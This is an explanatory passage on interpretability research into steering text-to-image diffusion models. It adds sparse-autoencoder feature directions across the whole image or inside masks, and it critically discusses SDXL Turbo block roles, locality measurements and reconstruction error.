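# Steering text-to-image models by switching on sparse features, across the whole image or inside a mask

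## How a learned feature is switched on during image generation

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt. People usually change the picture by changing the prompt. In feature steering, a researcher instead adds a fixed vector to the network's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, while the network is computing. The picture then gains something that was not in the prompt, such as a tiger's stripes or a cartoon style. The vector comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries features, and many of them correspond to something a person can name.

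SAEs came to image generators from research on language models. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained them on SDXL Turbo, a fast open-source text-to-image model, and found that adding a single feature changes the image in recognizable ways. Such a model represents the image as a grid of positions, so a feature can be added at every position (a global intervention) or only inside a chosen region (a masked intervention). This choice strongly affects how much else in the image changes, because of how information moves around the grid.

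### From noise to a picture

These generators are latent diffusion models or close relatives. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) uses two models. An image autoencoder (not the sparse kind) learns to compress a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and to expand a latent back into pixels. A diffusion model then learns to produce latents. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) uses an image autoencoder that turns a 256 by 256 color image into a latent of 32 by 32 cells with four numbers each, 48 times fewer numbers than the pixels take.

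The diffusion part rests on a simple corruption. Take a clean latent x₀, draw random noise ε of the same shape, and mix the two:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

As the step number t rises, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so xₜ is almost clean at small t and almost pure noise at large t. During training, the network receives xₜ, t and the prompt, and predicts the noise ε; the loss is the squared error of the prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it, then decodes the final latent into pixels.

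Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50 such denoising steps. SDXL Turbo needs between one and four. Coarse structure forms in the early steps and detail in the late ones, so it also matters when a feature goes in. (Many models run the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and amplify the difference; this is classifier-free guidance, and steering has to allow for it.)

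The denoising network can be a U-net or a diffusion transformer. The U-net, which Rombach and colleagues used, consists mostly of convolutions, layers that combine each cell with its neighbors. It passes the latent through increasingly coarse grids to a bottleneck, then back up through finer ones, with transformer blocks at some levels. Peebles and Xie replaced the U-net with the diffusion transformer, a stack of transformer blocks. It divides the latent into square patches at the start and keeps the same patches throughout. For example, dividing a 32 by 32 latent into 2 by 2 patches gives a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches.

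The parts of SDXL Turbo's U-net that Surkov and colleagues studied work on a 16 by 16 grid. In an image 512 pixels wide, each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Each position has a vector of 1,280 numbers. A transformer block takes all 256 vectors as input, computes an update for each and adds the update to that vector.

Each position takes in information from other positions and from the prompt through attention. In self-attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It scores one position's query against the keys of all positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and gives that position the weighted average of all the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. Cross-attention runs the same computation with queries from the image and with keys and values from the encoded prompt, so the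 positions where a dress is forming can use information from the word "red". Some transformers instead put the conditioning in the same sequence as the image patches, as Peebles and Xie tried with class labels, so that one attention operation covers both. In all these designs, every position can affect every other within a single block.

### What the sparse autoencoder learns

An image can also be steered with the network's own neurons, as Surkov and colleagues did for comparison, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition: a network can represent many more concepts than its activations have components if each concept gets a direction in activation space instead of its own component. These directions can't all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly so. Surkov and colleagues quote a bound by which a space of 1,280 dimensions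 holds at least 1.8 million unit vectors, no two of which have a dot product above 0.3. Concepts interfere when too many are active together, but this is tolerable because one picture involves few concepts. On this account, turning up a neuron pushes the activation partway along many directions at once.

An SAE tries to recover the directions. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed for language models, it has two steps:

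z = TopK(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

Here h is the activation at one position, E is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix and b is a learned offset. The list z has one entry per feature and is much longer than h. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one feature, so ĥ is the offset plus a weighted sum of at most k directions. Training adjusts E, D and b to make ĥ as close to h as possible.

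Earlier SAEs kept z sparse by penalizing the size of its entries, but the penalty needs tuning and shrinks every activation toward zero. TopK avoids both problems. In large dictionaries, many features also stop activating during training, up to 90 percent of them in Gao and colleagues' tests without countermeasures. Adding a loss term that reactivates these dead features and initializing the encoder better reduced this to 7 percent in their largest SAE.

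Surkov and colleagues applied this method to SDXL Turbo. They ran 1.5 million prompts through the model, recorded the updates of four transformer blocks, and trained separate SAEs for each block on the resulting 384 million vectors. The dictionary usually had 5,120 features, and k was 10 in the first SAEs and 160 in the best later ones. The same SAE is used at all 256 positions of a block, so the "tiger texture" feature has the same decoder direction in the top left corner as in the center. This is why it makes sense to paint a feature anywhere in the image.

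### Three ways to weight the same vector

Switching a feature on takes one line of arithmetic. Write f for its decoder direction and hᵢⱼ for the activation in row i and column j of the grid. Then

h′ᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ · f

and the generator carries on from h′ as if nothing had happened. Everything that distinguishes one intervention from another sits in the weights A. If Aᵢⱼ equals the same number α everywhere, the intervention is global. If Aᵢⱼ = α·Mᵢⱼ, where M is 1 inside a region and 0 outside, it is masked; Surkov and colleagues built a small app in which the user draws M with a brush. They also used Aᵢⱼ = β·Sᵢⱼ, where Sᵢⱼ is the activation that the encoder computes for this feature at this position. That makes the intervention proportional. With β = 1 it doubles the feature where it is already present, and with β = −1 it cancels it.

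The proportional version seems the gentlest of the three and is a sensible choice for strengthening something already in the picture, but it can't add anything new. For example, if the prompt describes a classroom and S for a tiger-stripe feature is 0 at every position, then β·S is also 0, however large β is. TopK makes these zeros exact by setting all but k features to 0 at each position. With k at 10 and 256 positions, at most 2,560 of the 5,120 features can be active anywhere on the grid, so at least half the dictionary must be inactive across all of it.

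For the block with the strongest effect on composition, Surkov and colleagues found that a feature was active somewhere in the image for only 6 percent of random prompts on average. Even for the hundred prompts that best matched a feature's description, the figure was 60 percent, though an AI model wrote the descriptions and some are probably wrong. Because a prompt often leaves a feature inactive, adding the feature where the prompt would not have put it requires forcing the activation, which means using an absolute strength α that doesn't depend on S.

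An absolute strength needs a unit. The decoder directions have length one, so α is the length of the added vector, but "strength 5" means little until one knows how long the activations themselves are. In one of their experiments Surkov and colleagues scaled each feature by its own average activation on images where it was active. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, which applies masked edits to diffusion transformers, tied the strength to the generator instead:

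h′ = h + M · ρ · R(t) · f

R(t) is the typical length of an activation at that layer and denoising step, so ρ = 0.15 means the added vector is 15 percent as long as a typical activation. Strengths from different papers are not comparable without a conversion like this.

Work on language models often uses another operation, clamping. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), for instance, sets a feature's activation to a chosen value α. If the feature was inactive, clamping adds α·f, the same as plain addition. If it was already active at level S, clamping adds (α − S)·f, which brings the activation to α, whereas plain addition would bring it to S + α.

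### Adding to the activation or rebuilding it

There are two routes from the formula to the network. One adds A·f straight to the original activation. The other encodes the activation with the SAE, edits the feature's entry in z, decodes, and gives the generator the decoded vector in place of the original. The routes would be equivalent if the SAE reconstructed perfectly, and it doesn't. Call the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ. The second route then delivers

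ĥ + A·f = h + A·f − e

The last term does not depend on the feature. It is present even when A is zero, and at every position that goes through the SAE, which makes it harder to keep an edit inside a mask.

To measure the effect of reconstruction error alone, Surkov and colleagues replaced a block's updates with the SAE's reconstructions on 100 prompts, without editing anything. For the composition block, an SAE with k = 10 captured 73.7 percent of the variance in the activations. The resulting images differed from the originals by 0.26 on LPIPS, a perceptual distance on which 0 means no measured difference. With k = 20, the SAE captured 78.8 percent of the variance and the distance fell to 0.22. Other blocks had smaller distances, as low as 0.11.

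They describe the deviations as minor, which seems fair for judging whether the SAE has learned something real, but less fair for judging a small edit, because a distance of 0.26 could easily hide the edit's own effect. They chose direct addition to keep this error out of their interventions. Reconstruction error also makes language models worse. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

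Direct addition still relies partly on the SAE. The decoder direction is a learned approximation, and the proportional version needs the encoder to obtain S. But where A is zero, the activation stays exactly the same, at least at the edited layer.

### What a mask does and does not confine

Suppose a user masks a 6 by 6 block of the 16 by 16 grid, which is 36 of the 256 positions, or 14 percent of the picture. At strength 5, each of those positions receives a vector of length 5. The squared size of the whole edit is the number of positions times the squared strength, so 36 × 25 = 900. The global edit at the same strength has a squared size of 256 × 25 = 6,400, about 7.1 times as large.

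A global edit and a masked edit "at equal strength" push each edited position equally hard, but the global edit applies a larger total push. Raising the masked strength by a factor of 16/6, about 2.7, would equalize the totals, but each masked position would then get a much harder push. The activations there may end up out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the generator produces by itself, and the later layers have had no training on such activations. No choice of strength equalizes both the total push and the push per position. When a global edit disturbs a picture more than a masked one, part of the reason may be that it changes more positions.

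The mask limits where the vector is added, but the effects spread beyond it. At the next self-attention layer, positions inside the mask supply changed keys and values. Each position outside takes a weighted average over the whole grid, including the masked part, so its own vector also changes within the same denoising step. In a U-net, convolutions also carry changes between neighboring positions, over longer distances on the coarser grids. The altered latent then becomes the input to the next step. The image decoder is usually convolutional too, so the edge of the mask is not sharp in the pixels.

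Some of this is desirable. A brighter lamp ought to light the wall behind it. But the spread can be large, as a test by Surkov and colleagues shows. They scaled features up in proportion to their activation, on images that activated them strongly, and compared pixels in the active area with pixels where the feature's activation was exactly zero, so that nothing had gone in there. Change is the summed difference over the three color channels, at most 765 per pixel. With β at 5, features in the composition block changed the active area by 101 and the untouched area by 79. In a later block, which mostly handles color and texture, the figures were 69 and 22. (The paper's caption gives the two columns in the opposite order, but its text says that the change is greater inside, and only this reading fits.)

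A change made at the later block has fewer layers left to spread through, which probably explains part of the gap, though composition also concerns the whole picture. Steering inside a drawn or computed mask also changes the image outside it. Xu and colleagues found an average LPIPS outside the mask between roughly 0.05 and 0.25 in every setup they steered, depending mostly on the generator.

### Two kinds of off-target change, and how to measure them

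An intervention inside a mask can change the image outside it, and an intervention that is left on can change images generated from other prompts. People often confuse these two side effects. A user who draws a mask for one picture only needs to check the rest of that picture. A developer who wants a generator never to produce a certain style would leave the suppression on for all users, and so needs to check how it affects unrelated images, such as pictures of bread or bicycles.

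An intervention can do well on one count and badly on the other. Proportional removal with β at −1 leaves the output numerically identical on any prompt where the feature stays inactive, which covers most random prompts at the 6 percent rate above. But where the feature is active, cancelling it may rearrange the whole scene. A faint global addition could alter every picture slightly without wrecking any of them. A fixed mask left on would put its feature into the same corner of every picture, regardless of what belonged there.

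One can test whether switching on a feature changes the image outside the target region by generating the image twice from the same prompt and starting noise, with and without the intervention, and comparing the area outside the target. Testing whether the intervention affects other prompts requires the same pair of runs for each prompt in a collection of unrelated ones.

The comparison itself usually relies on LPIPS, from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Counting pixel differences is a poor guide to what people see; blurring a photograph, for example, changes it a lot to the eye and little in the pixel values. LPIPS feeds both images through a vision network and compares the network's activations y and y′:

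d = Σₗ mean over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗ − y′ₗ)‖²

The sum runs over several layers l, the activations at each position are first rescaled to length one, and the weights wₗ set how much each channel counts. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on human judgments of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. People agreed with one another 73.9 percent of the time. Distances computed from standard vision networks matched human judgments 67 to 69 percent of the time, a real but moderate improvement over the 63.2 percent for plain pixel distance. The patches were only 64 pixels wide, a size chosen to bring out low-level appearance, so LPIPS is better evidence about texture and color than about whether the image still shows a dog. It also doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so a successful global change of style raises it just as a failed one does.

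To compare meaning, researchers use CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of its output vectors, which can come from an image and a caption or from two images. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on captioning traffic scenes, reports that CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs and that image-text scores usually range from 0 to 0.4. A score of 0.25 is therefore respectable. In Surkov and colleagues' tests, feature descriptions scored 0.12 against random images, 0.21 against images that strongly activated the feature, and 0.25 against images generated from the description itself.

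Scores between two images are much higher. Random pairs in the same tests averaged 0.57, and pairs from the same prompt averaged 0.89. Pairs of images that strongly activated the same feature in the composition block averaged 0.76, against 0.65 for pairs that shared a neuron. This is decent evidence that the features are more specific than neurons. Scores from different versions of CLIP are not directly comparable either. *CLIPScore* (2021), which made the similarity a standard measure for captions, warns that larger versions could have a different spread of values.

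## SDXL Turbo: one feature forced on unrelated prompts, everywhere and in drawn masks

Surkov and colleagues first posted their study of SDXL Turbo in October 2024 and presented a longer version at NeurIPS in 2025. In one experiment, they switched on each of twelve features at every position in images generated from unrelated prompts. They reported that this worked poorly for half of the features, so they also tried switching features on only inside hand-drawn masks. They showed few images, and nobody scored them. But other experiments in the study, some with quantitative results, explain much of why some features can be switched on everywhere and others need a mask.

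### What each of the four blocks does

SDXL Turbo's U-net has eleven transformer blocks that take in the prompt through cross-attention. To find which matter most, Surkov and colleagues removed each block's update in turn and checked the effect on five images. Four blocks near the middle of the network mattered most. Block down.2.1 is on the way down to the bottleneck, mid.0 is in the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 are on the way back up.

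Without down.2.1, the whole composition changed, including the objects' size, the direction they faced and the framing. Up.0.1 seemed to add most of the color and texture. People who work with the model had already noticed both effects, and called down.2.1 the composition block and up.0.1 the style block. Up.0.0 seemed to add local details, since the composition stayed mostly the same without it. Mid.0 had a subtle effect that the researchers found hard to describe.

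The test is weak because it relies on five images judged by eye, but its two main results match what users had found on their own. Goodfire, an interpretability company that later worked with the same block, also reports in *painting with concepts* that down.2.1 determines the main foreground and background elements.

These are the four blocks for which Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs. Most of the experiments below use the first SAEs, with 5,120 features and k = 10. (Generators that use classifier-free guidance need an adjustment, but SDXL Turbo runs without it by default.)

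### Twelve features on three unrelated prompts

A learned feature has only a number, so researchers have to infer what it represents from the images that activate it most. Six of the twelve features came from down.2.1 and six from up.0.1.

| Block | Feature | What the images that activate it strongly show |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 4998 | Cartoon animals and people |
| down.2.1 | 4074 | Anime characters |
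| down.2.1 | 2301 | A man with white hair and red eyes; a figure with horns |
| down.2.1 | 56 | Riders on horseback |
| down.2.1 | 59 | Decorated vases and jars |
| down.2.1 | 89 | The video games StarCraft 2 and Overwatch |
| up.0.1 | 4955 | An African wild dog; leopard print; animal-print furniture |
| up.0.1 | 4977 | Tigers |
| up.0.1 | 3718 | Giraffes |
| up.0.1 | 90 | Lions |
| up.0.1 | 1093 | Sunlight over mountains, trees and a lake |
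| up.0.1 | 2165 | Silhouettes at sunset; a black tractor on a yellow sign |

The three prompts were for a photo of a colorful model, a dog playing with a ball, and a classroom of excited students. None of them should activate a tiger or vase feature, so Surkov and colleagues forced each feature on. For simplicity, they did this at all 256 positions in the grid.

For up.0.1 they write that this "does not seem to be a well suitable strategy", because features in that block usually act locally. They raise no such objection for down.2.1. To show the difference, they made an example in which they drew masks by hand and switched features on only inside them, at a strength of 240. The texture then changed in the drawn region. (The number 240 is hard to interpret without knowing how long the block's activations usually are.)

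Their objection is easy to understand for feature 4977, which in ordinary images is active where there is a tiger or a picture of one. Forcing it at every position pushes the model to put tiger texture on the dog, the ball, the grass and the sky. A cartoon feature is different, because cartoon style normally covers the whole image.

This evidence is thin, though. Twelve features and three prompts give only 36 combinations, and the researchers selected the features themselves. They report no score or failure count, so we can't tell how often a global edit ruined the picture or how often a down.2.1 feature did nothing useful. They also didn't measure how much the image changed outside the drawn masks.

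Another difficulty with the comparison is that whoever draws the mask can see the dog and puts the stripes on it. A hand-drawn mask therefore both reduces the number of edited positions and brings in a person's judgment about where the feature belongs. A mask of the same size in an arbitrary place would have separated these two effects. A tiger texture on a random patch of classroom wall may well look just as wrong as one across the whole image, even though it covers less area.

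The researchers kept to the same division in their later work with SDXL base, the multi-step model from which SDXL Turbo derives. They were mainly studying the timing of an edit. They applied the "evil" feature (number 2301) and a cartoon feature across the whole grid, but applied features for ears, beards, fur, tiger texture and giraffe pattern only to chosen regions, such as a pirate's face or a cat's body. These choices show what the researchers, who had spent a lot of time with these features, thought would work.

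### One feature and an empty prompt

An unrelated prompt mixes the feature's effect with everything else in the picture. To see a feature by itself, Surkov and colleagues gave the model an empty prompt and turned off all the other features in the block. The block's update at each position then becomes

u′ᵢⱼ = γ · m · f

where f is the decoder direction, m is a size based on the feature's average activation, and γ is a multiplier that they set to 0.5, 1 and 2. The right-hand side does not depend on i or j, so this is a global intervention in its purest form. Every position gets the same vector, and the block contributes nothing else.

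The results differed sharply between blocks. EPFL's project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, describes the images from down.2.1 features as meaningful and those from up.0.1 features as texture-like. Features from up.0.0 produced abstract-looking images that the researchers could not easily connect with what the features do in ordinary pictures. Features from mid.0 barely affected the output.

For down.2.1, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, caption each feature from ordinary images that activated it to different degrees. They then measured the CLIP similarity between each caption and the feature's empty-prompt image. Random images scored 0.12 on average and ordinary images that strongly activated the feature scored 0.21. The empty-prompt images scored 0.19, so forcing the feature closed about three quarters of that gap. GPT-4o never saw the empty-prompt images when it wrote the captions,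 which rules out the most obvious form of circularity.

This test is better evidence about global forcing than the 36 combinations, because it averages over the features of the block instead of relying on a few hand-picked features. It shows that a down.2.1 feature can produce its concept when switched on across the whole image. But an empty prompt gives no dog or classroom to damage, so the test doesn't show what happens to a picture that was already about something else.

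For the other blocks, the researchers used a cruder score, the CLIP similarity between the empty-prompt image and the single word "texture". Up.0.1 scored 0.20, up.0.0 0.18, down.2.1 0.16 and mid.0 0.14. Random images scored 0.13, and photographs of real textures scored 0.18. The measure is a little suspect, because the up.0.1 images scored higher than the real textures. The up.0.0 images, which were abstract and which the researchers could not relate to anything, scored the same as the real textures. The word "texture" may fit any image without a clear object. The gap between up.0.1 and down.2.1 is still about twice the typical spread between features, so the blocks probably do differ in the way the pictures suggest.

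Down.2.1 features produce scenes, rather than the same result at all 256 positions, even though every position receives the same vector. This is partly because the positions already differ. Each has its own starting noise and carries information about where it is. SDXL Turbo has no explicit code for position in these grids, but Surkov and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a single vector) that recovered the row and column with 95.6 to 99.4 percent accuracy, depending on the block. The position information probably comes from the convolutions, which treat the edges of the grid differently from the middle.

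The probes read the input to each block, which the intervention does not change. A uniform addition at down.2.1 therefore goes into a grid whose center and corners are still distinguishable, and later layers can arrange a scene in it. By up.0.1, most of the layout is already set, so a uniform addition there produces a largely uniform surface.

### What the features do in a picture that suits them

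The researchers also studied one prompt in detail, for a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. For each block, they took the nine most active features and mapped where each was active. They then scaled each feature up and down in proportion to its activation and showed the results beside other images that activate it strongly. For down.2.1 and up.0.1, they also included the empty-prompt image. The sloth prompt activated all of these features by itself, so none of them is unrelated to it. The study is useful mainly for the two blocks that the experiment with twelve features left out.

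In up.0.0, scaling a feature had little effect on the regions where it was inactive. The researchers concluded that these features add local details and work only in a suitable context. In their conference slides, for example, Surkov and colleagues label the first two features of this block "glass stems" and "roof edges". In a classroom without glasses or roofs, such features have nothing to refine. This would also explain why an empty prompt, which offers no context, produced abstract images.

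In mid.0, most changes were subtle, but the maps of where the features were active made sense. One feature was active on the bottom right part of faces, another on the left part of animal faces, another on people in the background, and a fourth along the left border of the main object. The slides label two more "inside" and "highest in a group". The researchers hypothesize that this block deals with location and with relations between objects. If they are right, it is strange to force a mid.0 feature on across the whole image, because not everything in a picture can be, for example, the highest in its group.

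The four roles are not strict. The distinctions were less clear when the researchers looked at the first and last few features of each dictionary instead of selected ones. Some up.0.1 features add or remove parts of the scene, such as a dog's eyes, and down.2.1 has cartoon and anime features, which would ordinarily count as styles.

A color test gave similarly mixed results. If up.0.1 features stand for colors and textures, the regions that activate one of them should be similar in color. The researchers computed each feature's average color and measured how far the pixels in its active regions were from it, on a scale with a maximum of 765. The distance was 73.8 for up.0.1, between 84.7 and 86.3 for the other three blocks, and 90.7 for random images. Up.0.1 had the lowest distance, but features within a block typically varied by 15 to 21 points, so many features in the "style" block are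 no more tied to a color than those in other blocks.

### How far a change spreads from each block

The most informative numbers come from the locality test. Surkov and colleagues took images that strongly activated a feature and scaled the feature in proportion to its activation. They counted a pixel as inside the active area if the feature's activation there was above its median for the image, and as outside if the activation was zero.

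The outside pixels therefore received no edit, so any change there spread from elsewhere in the grid. Measuring that change isolates spread, even though the test uses no mask.

The multipliers were large. Setting β = 5 raises a feature to six times its normal activation, and β = 10 raises it to eleven times. Setting β = −1 removes the feature, and the negative values went well past that. At β = −10, the feature is at minus nine times its normal activation, a level the model never produces by itself.

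The table gives the average change inside the active area, the change outside it, and the ratio of the two. The maximum change is again 765.

| Block | β = −10 | β = −5 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 148.2 / 116.0 (1.3) | 124.2 / 94.4 (1.3) | 101.4 / 78.7 (1.3) | 128.9 / 105.6 (1.2) |
| mid.0 | 69.2 / 32.2 (2.1) | 39.4 / 18.5 (2.1) | 33.2 / 15.2 (2.2) | 59.9 / 29.8 (2.0) |
| up.0.0 | 105.3 / 38.4 (2.7) | 77.7 / 23.7 (3.3) | 63.6 / 23.3 (2.7) | 88.6 / 37.1 (2.4) |
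| up.0.1 | 125.0 / 26.8 (4.7) | 73.1 / 16.4 (4.5) | 68.6 / 21.9 (3.1) | 98.9 / 34.7 (2.8) |

The table above puts the inside value first, and the ratios assume that the paper's pairs of numbers follow the same order. Surkov and colleagues introduce the pairs as distances "outside and inside the active areas", but that order would mean every intervention changed the untouched pixels more than the edited ones. They also write that features in up.0.0 and up.0.1 have a larger effect inside than outside, and that the difference is smaller for down.2.1, which fits only the reverse order.

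For down.2.1, the ratio is about 1.3 at nearly every strength, so the area outside the mask changed almost 80 percent as much as the area inside it. Applying a composition feature only within a region therefore does little to keep its effect there. For up.0.1 at β = −10, the area outside the mask changed only 21 percent as much as the area inside.

The style block's ratio of 4.7 comes from suppressing features. Strengthening up.0.1 features instead lowered the ratio to about 3. The reason isn't clear. One guess is that attention copies a strengthened texture to similar-looking surfaces nearby, while an unnaturally negative activation gives the later layers nothing to copy. Spread also grew with strength. For up.0.1, raising β from 5 to 10 increased the change inside the active area by 44 percent and the change outside it by 59 percent. The change outside grew faster in all four blocks, so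 turning up a feature to make it more visible in one place is likely to alter the rest of the image more too.

The ratios could reflect the shape of the active areas rather than differences between the blocks. If a feature is active in scattered spots, every untouched pixel is close to an edited one, so some of the change will spill over. According to EPFL, activations are scattered in down.2.1 and up.0.1, and more concentrated in mid.0 and up.0.0. The block with the best ratio therefore did well despite its scattered activations, which makes its lead more convincing.

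The test has two weaknesses. It groups pixels just beyond the active area with pixels on the far side of the image, so it can't distinguish a blurry edge from a real change to the background. It also used images in which the feature was already active. Making a tiger's stripes six times stronger may disturb the surroundings less than adding stripes to a classroom that had none, and there is no equivalent table for forced features.

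### Why some blocks need a mask and others don't

An edit at down.2.1 passes through later blocks, including the other three, and each contains several layers of self-attention and cross-attention. Each layer can spread the change, which accounts for the ratio of 1.3. It can also fit the new element into the scene. This is presumably why using the same vector at every position can still produce a scene with objects in it, and why forcing a vase feature everywhere should give something closer to a picture of a vase than to 256 small vases.

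So boosting a composition feature across the whole image can still produce a coherent picture, but it may not preserve the original. Boosting a down.2.1 feature at β = 5 changed even the pixels it wasn't aimed at by 79 points, more than the same boost of an up.0.1 feature changed the pixels it was aimed at. This may be fine for someone who wants a cartoon version of a dog with a ball, but probably not for someone who wants the same dog in the same pose, and a mask would be of limited help.

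An edit at up.0.1 has fewer layers left to pass through. The vector at each position fairly directly affects the color and texture of its own square of the image, and later layers do little to move a texture off the sky and onto the dog, so the edit has to be in the right place from the start. In an ordinary image, the earlier layers determine where the up.0.1 feature is active. Forcing the feature everywhere discards this location information, and a mask restores some of it. The mask is effective because, with so little later processing, the change mostly stays where it is applied.

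Not every up.0.1 feature should need a mask. Feature 1093, for sunlight over a landscape, could plausibly cover most of a picture. The block is a convenient guide, but it seems to matter more whether the feature represents something that normally fills an image or only part of it. Nobody has tested this directly on these features. A test could compare global edits within a single block, using some features that are naturally active over large areas and others that are active over small ones.

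Up.0.0 probably needs a mask, but a mask alone is not enough. Its ratios of 2.4 to 3.3 mean that an edit stays reasonably local, but the mask has to cover an object of the right kind, such as a glass for a glass-stem feature. Scaling the feature where it is already active avoids this problem but never adds anything new. Mid.0 has a ratio of around 2, but its effects are so small that it hardly matters whether they stay local. A boost of β = 5 changed the active area by 33 points, a third of the figure for down.2.1.

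### What the autoencoder changes by itself

Replacing a block's update with the SAE's reconstruction alters the image even without any edits. Surkov and colleagues measured this for all four blocks, with SAEs of several sizes. The table shows the results for the kind of SAE used in the experiments above, with k = 10 and 5,120 features. The pixel change is on the same scale as in the locality test.

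| Block | Variance captured | LPIPS | Mean pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 73.7% | 0.26 | 65.0 |
| mid.0 | 58.8% | 0.16 | 44.0 |
| up.0.0 | 64.2% | 0.16 | 42.1 |
| up.0.1 | 67.1% | 0.15 | 39.8 |

The SAE for down.2.1 captured the largest share of the variance but damaged the image most. How well an SAE reconstructs a block's output is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the image, at least across blocks. A small error in composition can move an object, while a larger error in texture may hardly show.

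Bigger and less sparse SAEs had lower error in every block. For up.0.1, LPIPS fell from 0.21 with 640 features and k = 5 to 0.11 with 5,120 features and k = 20. For down.2.1, the same change lowered it from 0.34 to 0.22, which is still a considerable error.

Because of these errors, the researchers add decoder directions to the original update. The errors look large next to the results of the locality test, though the researchers call them minor. At β = 5, the change outside the active area was 21.9 for up.0.1 and 23.3 for up.0.0, while reconstruction alone changed images by about 40 for both. For mid.0, reconstruction changed images by 44, more than the 33 that the boost produced inside the active area. The two tests used different images, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. If Surkov and colleagues had passed reconstructions through the network and compared the result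 with the untouched original, the SAE's errors could easily have hidden most of the locality they found in the later blocks. For steering through reconstructions, an unedited reconstruction is a fairer baseline than the original image.

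## Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL: masked and whole-image edits at different denoising steps

SDXL Turbo can generate an image in one step, so there is no choice of when to switch on a feature. Most generators take dozens of steps, and the timing affects what a mask covers. In early steps it covers an area where an object could form, and by later steps that area contains whatever has already formed.

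Two studies tested edits at different points in generation. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) compared masked and global edits at three stages of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open-source U-net model. Surkov and colleagues took the features they had learned on SDXL Turbo and switched them on during different parts of a 25-step run of SDXL base.

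### One autoencoder per stage

Tinaz and colleagues measure progress by a noise level t, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a clean image). They ran the model for 50 steps on each of 200,000 prompts and recorded the updates of three transformer blocks at t = 1, 0.5 and 0. One block is in the U-net's bottleneck, where the grid is 8 by 8. The other two are the nearest blocks on either side, where the grid is 16 by 16. They trained a separate SAE for each combination of block and noise level, each with 5,120 features and a k of 10 or 20.

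Using a separate SAE for each stage lets the dictionary differ between stages. But a feature at one stage may have no counterpart at another, so the researchers had to match features by their labels.

To label features, Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o write captions, but Tinaz and colleagues worried that a language model would bring in its own biases and cost too much to run on many images. They instead generated images from 40,000 new prompts and used three vision models to list the objects in each image, find them and trace their outlines. They labeled a feature "dog" if its active area matched the outline of a dog with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area that two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. A feature can have several labels, and one was labeled "field", "pasture", "lawn" and "golf course".

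This works for objects, but styles have no outline, so the researchers also looked for style features by checking which images activated each candidate most.

Most features were active on one kind of thing, such as pavement or faces. Some were active roughly evenly across the whole image, and the researchers think these represent style or setting. A few were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. The researchers suspect the SAE uses these as filler when it can't find k meaningful features.

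### How early the layout is settled

Tinaz and colleagues used the feature labels to try to predict where objects would appear in the finished image. At each position, they took the labels of the most active features and averaged their word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. They then compared this average with the embedding of a noun from the prompt, such as "church". The positions where the two were similar enough formed the predicted mask.

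In a test on 5,000 new prompts, the bottleneck features predicted object locations even in the first denoising step, with an average IoU of about 0.26 against the vision models' outlines. At that step, the model's own estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognizable.

This is a rough prediction. If the predicted and actual masks were the same size, an IoU of 0.26 would mean about two fifths of each mask overlapped the other. Objects in pictures also tend to be near the center, so guessing the center every time would produce some of that overlap. But the result suggests the prompt and starting noise already contain a good deal of information about the layout.

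Accuracy improved little after t = 0.5, partly because the reference outlines were flawed. The researchers judged that the predictions at t = 0 were often better than those outlines. The late features were also more specific. At t = 0, the mask for one church left out the doors and windows, presumably because those areas activated their own features.

All three blocks contained this information. The block after the bottleneck gave the most accurate masks. The bottleneck gave the least accurate ones, probably because its grid is so coarse. This is consistent with the different roles that Surkov and colleagues found for blocks in SDXL Turbo, since a block can contain information about the layout without determining it.

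### Forcing an object into one quarter of the image

Features can predict the layout without controlling it, so Tinaz and colleagues tested whether changing the features would change the layout. They tried to confine an object to one quadrant of the picture by editing the bottleneck block. They took every feature whose labels included the object's name, and planned to set these features to a high value inside the quadrant, which covers 16 of the 64 positions, and to zero everywhere else.

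Like Surkov and colleagues, they avoided passing the SAE's reconstruction through the network, and added decoder directions to the original activation instead:

h′ᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ + β · ‖zᵢⱼ‖ · Σ f inside the quadrant

h′ᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ − Σ f outside it

Here h is the block's update, the sum runs over the decoder directions of the chosen features, and ‖zᵢⱼ‖ is the norm of the feature activation vector at that position. The researchers added this norm as a factor because no single β worked for all objects.

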